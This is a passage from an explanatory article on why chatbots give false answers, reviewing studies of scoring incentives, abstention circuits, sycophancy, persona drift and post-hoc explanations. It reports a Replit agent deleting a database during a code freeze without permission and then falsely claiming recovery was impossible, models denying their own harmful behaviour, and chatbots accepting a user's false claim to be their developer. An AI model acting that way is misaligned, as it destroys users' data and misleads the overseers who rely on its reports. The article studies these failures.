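This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

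*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, uses two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. The last two rows of the table apply the two scoring rules to OpenAI's percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
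| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests for this kind of scoring and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks answers from 1 to 10. Even there, saying "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and which model to release, so they can unintentionally favor models that guess at many points.

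Their remedy is to change the main tests instead of adding a few special ones for hallucination. They propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer and the credit for abstaining. Some entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT work this way. A model could then guess when a mistake carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

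### Objections to the scoring explanation

OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", and a developer can deduct points for errors in its own training regardless of how public rankings score them. Kalai and colleagues reply that companies still choose models by their headline scores on public tests. A technique that makes a model abstain more will often lower its accuracy, which makes it harder to adopt.

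The pressure from accuracy tests can't be overwhelming, though. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of the questions and scored slightly below an older model on accuracy. This supports the weaker claim that accuracy tests slow progress against hallucination but do not prevent it.

The 2025 work also had little evidence behind it at first. Vempala called it "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first normally and then with a consistency check, in which it wrote two separate answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained.

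Kalai and colleagues report each model's score with no penalty and with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
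| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the false answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check each time, as the theory predicts.

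When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero penalty, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues changed the method and had it choose the better of its two answers. The gain there shows that a second attempt helps, but it is little evidence about abstention.

Stating the rule made a difference even without the check. When Grok 4 was told of a one-point penalty, its score under that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 per question. When Claude Opus 4.5 was asked for its best guess, it got 46% right instead of 37%, so caution had evidently led it to withhold some correct answers.

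But stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. When each error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. Answering "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher. The prompts stated the penalty, so the models must have either estimated their chances of being right poorly or failed to act on those estimates. Training with such penalties might correct this, but the experiment didn't test that, because it changed only the prompts and the scoring. It also can't show how much past accuracy tests contributed to how these models behave.

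Web search reduces errors by supplying missing facts, but when a search finds nothing, an accuracy test still rewards a guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own remedy is limited because users rarely state how confident a chatbot should be before it answers. A model that correctly declines to answer when given an explicit confidence rule could still guess in an ordinary conversation.

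### How often current models still invent answers

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the four models on SimpleQA, and it also gave the fewest false answers because it answered more questions correctly. But when it did not give the right answer, it gave a false one about 28 times out of 29 instead of abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a false answer to about half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

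Hallucination can be measured in two ways, and reports often give only one. The share of all questions that a model answers falsely indicates how often a user will be misled. The share of false answers among only the questions it didn't answer correctly indicates how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. The second measure is more useful for questions about a chatbot's own origins, because the model may have almost no correct information about them.

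A figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, seems to be of this kind. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model answered 57% of the questions in its knowledge test correctly, a record at the time. When the model did not know the answer, it was wrong "nearly nine times out of ten". If that means it gave false answers to nearly nine-tenths of the remaining 43%, then it answered a little under 40% of all the questions falsely. This report is second-hand, and the site overstates the *Nature* article's conclusion by calling the result "structurally inevitable". Kalai and colleagues argue that it is not inevitable in finished chatbots, since these can abstain.

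GPT-5's results on SimpleQA imply a similar rate. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 51 correctly, and it gave false answers to 44 of those. The two tests use different questions, so OpenAI may have made progress between the models despite the similar rates. Both tests ask for obscure facts, such as the years a particular nineteenth-century politician was vice president. People's everyday questions are probably easier on average, so false answers to them are probably rarer.

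Smaller models show the same behaviour on unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models from five developers. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that lacked the necessary information, and some needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. Just before each model's first word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen to 41% for a version of Google's Gemma.

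That comparison is a good guide to behaviour, as it matched what the models went on to write in 97.6% of cases. But the rates can't be applied directly to questions about a chatbot's staff, because those differ from questions with a missing document, and because the models had less information about their own limits, from their instructions or the passage, than a person would.

### Familiar names and the decision to answer

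Scoring explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that become active for a recognisable subject, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

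Researchers found features in the model that were active when it could not answer a question. Features that represent the assistant's role in a conversation directly strengthened these "can't answer" features, so the researchers concluded that the model declines by default. A familiar name can override this default, because features for well-known people suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer.

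Michael Jordan is one of the familiar names, so when someone asks which sport he plays, features for Jordan suppress the default and promote "basketball". The researchers also found a more general effect, in which the word "sport" in the question promotes the names of sports. The wording of the question therefore makes some kinds of answer more likely, whether or not the model has the particular fact.

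The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a reader's review of the research, ht0324 gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model has enough information about him to treat his name as known, which suppresses its tendency to decline. If it can't recall a paper he wrote, it may therefore invent a title.

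The researchers tested part of this account by strengthening or weakening the model's features for known and unknown answers. These changes could make the model answer as though it had information it lacked, or decline questions it could normally answer. This shows that the features affect whether the model answers or declines.

The evidence for the rest is weaker. The researchers inferred from the connections they traced that the model declines to answer by default, and they said they had "some evidence" for their explanation of the invented paper. They chose to present cases where their method worked, and said that it failed in many others. They also left open whether the model has any real access to the limits of its knowledge. It may only estimate, from how familiar a name is, that it can probably answer.

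Independent work supports the role of familiarity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) found directions in other models' internal activity that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Changing the activity along these directions made a model refuse questions about known subjects and invent facts about unknown ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

In the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a small group of components, typically about 5% of those examined, had the most influence on whether the model answered or abstained. Components that favour answering tended to act early, while those that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the tendency to decline seems to come first, and familiarity removes it. The difference could reflect the models or the questions, since the Anthropic study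 concerned famous names and many of Nguyen and colleagues' questions depended on a supplied passage.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret their result as a failure to use information the model already has. The evidence for this is good across large groups of questions, because the models' internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance. The interpretation is less certain for any single false answer, because the signal may have been absent or misleading in that case.

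These internal signals show some practical promise. A small program that Nguyen and colleagues trained on them chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did on their own. It also cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5, which matters because a chatbot that declines too many ordinary questions is not very useful.

### Questions about the chatbot itself

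None of these studies asked chatbots who had built them. Applying the results to self-reports is an inference, but much of it is straightforward.

The names of a chatbot's developers and the size of their team are arbitrary facts, like birthdays, and the training text is unlikely to include them. A model can't work out from general patterns that a team had twelve members or that Rachel Kim led it. It can learn the company's name, however, because identity training can repeat that name many times.

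However, a plausible answer has a very familiar form, because companies often write about their diverse teams, the communities they consulted and the research behind a product. A model that has learned from such writing can easily invent a nonprofit with a suitable name and a round number of interviews. The bound on errors is strongest in cases like this, where there are many possible false versions and perhaps one true one.

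A familiar name in a question may make a model more likely to guess. A question about who at Meta created a character, for example, contains the name of one of the world's best-known companies. If Meta's models have a mechanism like Claude's, that name could suppress a tendency to decline to answer, even though the model has no information about the team. Nobody has reported testing this on Grandpa Brian or Liv, and the studies did not include their models.

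The scoring explanation applies less directly to a chatbot's answers about itself. The ten tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, but not a chatbot's origins. Scoring could affect these answers only if a habit of guessing when uncertain carries over from other kinds of questions. That seems likely, but it needs a separate test.

Kalai and colleagues exempt fiction from their account, since a model should produce false statements when someone asks for a story. Brian's persona included an invented childhood, and the model had no clear signal that a question about its real creators called for a different kind of answer. Some of Brian's replies may therefore have been fiction continued where it was no longer appropriate, rather than the kind of guesses the scoring argument describes.

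Guesses about a chatbot's origins should be easier to correct than most, because the chatbot's makers can find out much of what they told it about itself. The designer of a general knowledge test, by contrast, can't tell which facts a model had the chance to learn.

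## Why does further questioning bring further invention?

A habit of guessing could explain why Brian named a nonprofit that doesn't exist, but not why Morrow's follow-up questions produced a new biography, a motive and then a confession.

Research on longer conversations suggests four influences on a chatbot's later answers. A model builds on false claims already in the conversation. It tends to accept what a question takes for granted, and it may change an answer because the user objects. Long talk about what the model is can also draw it away from its usual persona. Researchers have mostly tested these influences one at a time, usually without asking the chatbot about its origins, so applying the results to Brian is an inference.

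### False claims that later claims build on

A chatbot's earlier answers, including any false ones, help determine its next words. Most writing is consistent with itself, so a continuation that fits a false answer is usually more likely than one that contradicts it.

Zhang, Press and colleagues tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. They asked whether a number was prime in one set, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college in another, and whether a list of flights connected two cities in the third.

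These questions take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the steps. ChatGPT got 40% right on average and GPT-4 got 17%. They followed every wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but that product is 9685.

The researchers then opened a new conversation and asked about the false step alone, such as whether 9677 was divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false steps and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The published version, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), adds a Llama 2 model, which rejected 94%. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain all of these errors, because the same model often gave the right answer when its earlier mistake wasn't in the conversation. The rates may be somewhat too high, since the right answer to the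 question that tested each false step was always "no", and a model that tended to answer "no" would have done well.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed most of the wrong answers, and many current models now write out their reasoning by default. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning included a false step that it could reject when asked about it separately. An error in the reasoning can lead to further errors, just as an error in the first word can.

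*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for the same effect in long factual answers by newer models. In the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models tested, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio was 1.71 in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

After a supported claim, the smallest model made an unsupported one 74% of the time and the larger model 29% of the time. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model did better in both situations, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading, although the relative effect of an earlier mistake grew with size.

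Some of that effect could come from hard topics, on which a model is likely to make several mistakes anyway. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. He also used a stronger model to adjust the word choices between one unsupported claim and the next, which prevented 21 to 60% of the later claims. This suggests that the first mistake helps cause the second, though the stronger model's knowledge may also have prevented some of them.

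Both studies concern mistakes within a single reply. Across replies, the influence of earlier text depends on how much there is. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) set up conversations in which a chatbot presented itself as the user's only support, and others in which it encouraged the user to turn to other people. When both kinds continued with identical neutral messages, they stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale, even after Chen replaced the system prompt that had created the difference.

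Deleting the turns that had shifted the chatbot's behaviour returned it to its earlier level, but continuing the conversation with those turns left in did almost nothing to restore it. In short conversations, the influence of a single assertion fell by about 80% with each turn. A story told over many turns is therefore likely to last, although one false sentence may fade. Chen measured the chatbot's stance towards the user in fairly small models, so the same may not hold for an invented biography.

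### What a question takes for granted

"Why did you lie?" is a leading question because it presupposes that the listener lied. Anyone who answers with a reason has accepted that premise. To avoid accepting it, a chatbot has to reject the premise instead of giving a reason.

Models often fail to identify and refute false presuppositions in questions, according to earlier work reviewed in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026). In one 2024 study of health questions, models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly.

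*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that when a user stated a mistaken belief, all three Chinese models tested sometimes switched to the user's wrong answer, whether they had first answered correctly or been uncertain. When the models reasoned before answering, they were less likely to go from a correct answer to uncertainty, but more likely to go from uncertainty to the user's wrong answer. The second result is more relevant to self-reports, because a chatbot usually starts with no information about its developers.

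One possible reason is that models trained to satisfy users may accept a claim because they can't refute it, as *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests. A chatbot with no record of its own development can refute very few claims about it.

The words of a question can also favour certain answers without presupposing them. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), mentioning "Lion King" makes a model more likely to produce the name Elton John. Morrow's question about profit may have worked similarly, since it introduced the motive that the chatbot then confirmed.

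Friendly questions can also lead chatbots to invent answers. Chen found that when the user's messages invited the chatbot to share something personal in return, models invented details about themselves in about 40% of turns, such as pets, a working-class childhood or a recent breakup. A single instruction stopped this, so the models could evidently have answered without inventing these details.

Some users ask chatbots to share a secret. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example of a user who promises not to report the chatbot and asks, "just between us", whether it experiences things. In one sample reply, the chatbot confides that there is "a kind of... presence". In the other, it denies that it is hiding something and says it doesn't know. The example shows how such a question can encourage a confession, but not how often models give one.

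Even a model that corrects the user may not do so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which includes a study with 300 crowdworkers, describes models' responses to factual errors as ambiguous and ineffective.

The table below illustrates this with paraphrases of two of Morrow's questions. It does not report an experiment, and nobody is known to have asked Brian the neutral versions.

| Leading version | What it presupposes | Neutral version | What it presupposes |
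|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you lie? | The chatbot believed its earlier answer was false, had a motive for giving it, and can report that motive. | What information do you have, if any, about whether Seniors Share Wisdom exists? | Almost nothing, since the name is already in the conversation. |
| What is your true nature? | The character hides something more real, and the chatbot knows what it is. | Do you have any reliable information about how this program works? | A program is producing the replies. |

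The leading version of the first question calls for a motive, and Brian gave one, "diversity and representation". The neutral version can be answered with "none".

Two of the influences can combine, as in the second question. Morrow took the phrase "true nature" from Brian's previous reply, so the chatbot could build its next answer on both its own words and the reporter's question.

Asking a neutral question avoids suggesting an answer but doesn't give the chatbot the fact it lacks. Morrow asked when Brian had first appeared on Instagram, which assumed only that it had appeared there. That was true, but the chatbot still gave the wrong year.

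### What happens when the user objects

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. A common test is to respond to a model's answer with "Are you sure?" According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after this kind of challenge and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

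A reversal can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted changes in both directions in small open models answering multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a short or a long reply before choosing again. The reply limits below are in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

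| Model | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

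The changes for OLMo-2 and the small loss for Qwen3-4B could be due to chance. The gains for the two Qwen models with long replies are less likely to be. So a challenge helped when the model had room to work through the question again.

If a is the share of first answers that were right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

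Qwen3-4B's first answers were right 66% of the time. With long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers when challenged, which added 14.7 points (0.34 × 43.2%), and it changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, which took away 9.0 points (0.66 × 13.6%). The difference is the 5.7-point gain in the table. The more often a model is right at first, the more right answers it can lose when challenged.

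Some earlier tests may have made challenges look more harmful than they are by including a request for short replies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reproduces the wording of a sycophancy benchmark, SycEval, in which the user disputes the answer and demands "a CONCISE response!!!" in the same message.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a less encouraging result with short factual questions. In some conversations, the user only asked again, agreed or objected. In others, the user also gave a right or wrong answer, and models often adopted it whether or not it was true. Objecting without giving an answer made some models abandon correct answers but rarely led models to correct wrong ones.

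Tran then examined 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked a second time. The table shows how many became correct under different treatments.

| What the user did next | Errors corrected, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| Kept asking, up to the fifth turn | 2 |
| Started a new chat | 0 |
| Offered the option to abstain | 0 |
| Said "I don't know" | 5 |
| Supplied the right answer | 75 to 95%, depending on wording |

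In two further rounds with four models, every approach that left out the answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors. The low rate may be partly due to the wording, because the user's request to answer again included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong.

The option to abstain stopped most of the false statements but didn't correct any of them. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the questions it had persistently got wrong. It also abstained on 62% of those it had repeatedly got right, so the option made the model much more cautious overall.

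The two studies are compatible. A model that reconsiders a multiple-choice problem can find a mistake in its reasoning, and it has only three other options to choose from. Reconsidering doesn't help with an obscure fact that the model never learned. Tran also asked for brief answers, which may have prevented some corrections. Questions about who built a chatbot are more like Tran's questions than like the multiple-choice problems.

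A model questioned about itself can also replace one false answer with another, which these rates don't show. Lee counts changes between right and wrong, and Tran counts an answer as still wrong even if the model has replaced it with a different false one. Brian did this when it replaced its story about the nonprofit with a composite of real elders' lives. There are countless false accounts of a development team, so a model that changes a false account without new information will almost certainly produce another.

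Models agree with users more often when the challenge is worded more aggressively. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found this by testing eleven wordings on 1,000 questions each, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Repeated objections can also make a model give in. In an example from *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a model rejected the claim that swimming straight after eating causes dangerous cramps. It kept rejecting the claim through three rounds of objections, then gave in on the fifth turn.

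Models can also repeat the same falsehood, as Bard did when it kept naming Baidu as its developer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models asked directly about their own harmful behaviour tended to understate it, and on two tests they denied it almost every time. A user who asks an ordinary assistant about its faults may therefore get a false denial, while Morrow got an elaborate confession. Which one a user gets depends on the question, the model's training and the conversation so far, so neither is good evidence on its own.

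### A user who claimed to be the developer

A user can also make a false claim about who they are. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user claimed to have helped develop each of five chatbots. At first, all five declined to accept this without proof. The researchers then asked each chatbot to write its own test for telling a developer from an ordinary user, and answered the questions with detailed technical material but no credential that could confirm anyone's identity.

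Claude refused to write a test because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT wrote one, but said that good answers could show only what the user knew, not who the user was. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote tests, judged the answers convincing and declared the user verified. Llama 3.2 also accepted the user as its developer.

None of the chatbots had a record to check the answers against, so those that gave a verdict could judge only how plausible the answers were. Later replies could then build on the accepted identity. Qwen, for example, welcomed the user back and offered help with its code.

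Llama went further and claimed that it could directly see its own settings, its training data and the computers it was running on. It described a cloud system, although the researchers were running it on a Windows computer. They did not record the real settings, so some of its values could have been right by luck. But nothing showed that the model could observe them.

Accepting the false identity did not remove every restriction. Llama still refused requests for server names, passwords and similar secrets. Qwen and Mistral replied that verified users got no extra access, but this is weaker evidence because those replies are self-reports too.

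The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often, since Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model instead of a rate. It also can't show that Llama is unusually prone to such claims, because Llama had a longer conversation that included direct questions about what it could observe, and the other four models were not asked the same questions.

### Long conversations about what the model is

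Post-training gives most chatbots the default persona of a helpful assistant. Persona drift is a gradual movement away from that persona during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured it by placing a model's internal activity on a scale from assistant-like to unlike an assistant. GPT-5 played the user and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B replied, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each type of subject.

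Qwen stayed close to the assistant persona when the subject was coding or writing. It moved much further from that persona in conversations that resembled therapy, and in philosophical ones about AI's abilities and self-awareness. GPT-5 was not trying to get Qwen to break its rules, so the subject alone seems to have been enough to cause the shift.

A common explanation is that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes this hypothesis to a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds. However, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that the model in that study was talking to itself. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit and produced only slight drift.

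The subject of the questions may matter because post-training leaves much about the assistant undefined. *Attractor States* describes an argument that the assistant is an incomplete fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training. There are many examples of an assistant fixing code, but when a user asks what the assistant really is, the model may have to rely more on fiction and speculation about AI.

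Brian's later answers fit this account, since it began as a kindly grandfather and ended up comparing its affection to the tactics of cult leaders. But Morrow's questions were pushing it in the same direction, and one transcript isn't enough to separate the two influences. Also, *The Assistant Axis* measured internal activity, and a model can move along its scale without making a false statement.

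In a control test in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models that worked from their own text about consciousness made almost no claims to have experiences. They did make such claims when instructed to attend to their own processing. The paper argues that sycophancy and ordinary confabulation can't fully explain these claims, and it leaves open whether they reflect real experience or a sophisticated simulation. This complicates any general account of what models say about their inner lives, but it has little bearing on why a chatbot would invent a nonprofit.

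### People who give false answers under questioning

Doctors had described people inventing answers to questions long before chatbots existed. A provoked confabulation is a false account given in response to a direct question, while a spontaneous one arises without prompting. In *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (2023), Caetano, Pinho and colleagues trace the idea to 1901, when Bonhoeffer wrote of a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. They note that healthy people can give such answers too.

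*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient with memory loss from brain damage. He correctly reported that he was married with four children, but when asked how long he had been married, he said four months instead of 30 years. This was a primary confabulation. When the questioner asked how he could have four children after four months, Henry said, also falsely, that they were adopted. This second falsehood, which defended the first, was a secondary confabulation.

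*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (2020), by Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, describes a 77-year-old patient who told stories of journeys she had never made. When doctors asked about the inconsistencies, she gave plausible explanations, including one for why there were no photographs. Liv's explanation about "demographic guessing tools" was similar, because it reconciled two incompatible family histories after a user had pointed out the conflict.

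Brian's confession has a closer parallel in police interviews. Interrogative suggestibility is a person's tendency to accept what a questioner implies, or to change an answer under pressure. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (Gudjonsson, 2021) distinguishes people who confess falsely to escape the pressure from those whom the police convince that they committed the crime. People in the second group often come to distrust their own memories.

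Longer questioning is associated with false confessions. US police officers estimated that their interrogations typically lasted between 1.6 and 4.2 hours, whereas the average in a set of proven false confessions was 16.3 hours. These figures don't prove that length causes false confessions, since police may question people for longer in serious or difficult cases. Suggestibility also varies with the person's attitude to the questioner. Engin Raghip, whose murder conviction an English court later overturned, had an average suggestibility score when an expert he distrusted tested him, but an abnormally high one when Gudjonsson did.

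Henry's case differs from a chatbot's in several ways. Henry once knew how long he had been married, but a chatbot asked about its developers probably never had the information. According to Bortolotti, Henry also believed what he said; a person who knowingly says something false is engaged in a form of lying, not confabulation. Nobody has established that Brian's replies expressed a belief, so they can be called "confabulation" only in a sense that doesn't require belief.

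Police pressure works on people who may be frightened, isolated or exhausted. There is no evidence that anything comparable affects a chatbot, which can reverse an answer after one mild sentence. The distinction between giving in and being persuaded is also hard to apply to a chatbot. When its replies were long, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its responses to Lee's challenge with a concession such as "You're right", yet it abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. This shows that the model can agree politely without changing its answer, but not whether it has a private belief in either case.

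Unlike the police, a chatbot's user can also delete the conversation and ask again without any trace of the earlier questions. If the new answer differs, at least one of the two is wrong. If it is the same, that is only weak evidence that it is correct, because a model can repeat a mistake it learned in training. None of Tran's 81 persistent errors became correct in a new chat.

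## Can a chatbot explain why it said something false?

When Morrow asked Grandpa Brian why it had lied, the chatbot gave a motive. This was a post-hoc explanation, which a chatbot writes after it has finished the answer, though many readers would take it as a report of how the answer came about. People use post-hoc explanations to find faults in a program and to judge whether its reasons are good. The explanations are reliable for this only if the process that produces them has some connection to the process that produced the answer.

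### How a chatbot writes an explanation

A language model runs its network once for each new word fragment it writes, and each run is called a forward pass. One series of passes produces the answer. If the user then asks for a reason, a new series begins, and its input includes the finished answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees that the later passes use the internal state that led to the answer. They could produce a plausible reason from the text alone, as a stranger reading the transcript could.

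When a chatbot explains why it gave a false answer, much of the internal activity that led to the answer may still be available, because the user's question is still part of the conversation. Researchers don't know whether the explanation depends on that activity.

To study this, Eftekharizadeh gave small models multiple-choice questions and supplied a cause that was known in advance. Before each question came a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was X, where X was always a wrong option. The effect of the sentence is

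P(model answers X, with the sentence) − P(model answers X, without it)

Across 2,116 questions, three models picked the wrong option about 22% of the time without the sentence and well over 80% of the time with it, an increase of between 64 and 68 percentage points.

The models then had to continue a text that began "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The explanations gave the expert's opinion as the reason no more than 1.8% of the time for three of the four models tested, and 6.4% of the time for the fourth. The expert's supposed opinion had often caused the answer, but the models usually gave some other reason.

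The transcripts can't show whether the explanations had anything to do with the real cause. The model may have ignored the expert's sentence when it wrote the explanation, or the sentence may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it, and the text would be the same in either case.

Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the models' internal activity, and found that this kind of evidence can mislead too. In the strongest case, a pattern in one model's activity revealed very accurately which option the expert had named. Changing the activity along that pattern shifted the probabilities of the words in the explanation, but most of the shift had little to do with the option the expert had named. A second pattern, which Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels, produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Without that comparison, the shift would have looked like proof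 that the model was using the information.

One model did pass one of the tests, but that test compared changes of unequal size, so the result is hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes that nobody has established a causal link in these models, which doesn't rule one out. The three models with published effect sizes are also far smaller than those behind the main commercial chatbots.

Requesting the reason along with the answer does not solve the problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can change the model's decision, so the model may explain a different answer from the one it would otherwise have given.

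### The agent that deleted a database

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as writing and running software. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to software investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was supposed to leave the system unchanged. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, according to Fortune (2025).

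In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore the data with a rollback, a function that returns a system to an earlier state. He then reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune says he recovered the data manually, but in either account the agent was wrong that the data was gone. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature that said it also covered "any database changes".

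When Lemkin pressed the agent, it produced something like a confession that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", "panicked" and run commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware.

Masad confirmed the agent's claim that it deleted data, and logs of its commands could show what it ran. No comparable evidence supports the agent's claim that it panicked. Stories about people who break important computer systems often include panic, so a model could write that it panicked without having any internal state resembling panic. The confession also repeated that the agent had "destroyed all production data", which was misleading because Lemkin got the data back.

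Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer about the rollback or not known which recovery options it had. Further questions could not have settled which, but trying to recover the data showed that the answer was false. Masad announced fixes to Replit that also did not depend on the agent's account of itself: a separation between test and live databases, improvements to the rollback system, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

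In August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then gave users conflicting explanations for the suspension. Some of these explanations must have been wrong, but users could not tell which from the replies alone. A chatbot doesn't know why a website suspended its account unless someone gives it that information.

### Models that criticised their own mistakes

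A fluent admission of error can make a model seem to understand what went wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) tested how closely such admissions are related to good judgement. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its author's age and gender, and to say how confident they were.

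The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee chose the texts because their styles go against stereotypes. DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials.

In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its original choices, whether right or wrong. The table shows each model's accuracy and confidence when it saw the answers without any background, and how many of its explanations mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping. Some of these explanations come from sessions in which Lee had added context to the texts. Random guessing would give 33% accuracy.

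| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
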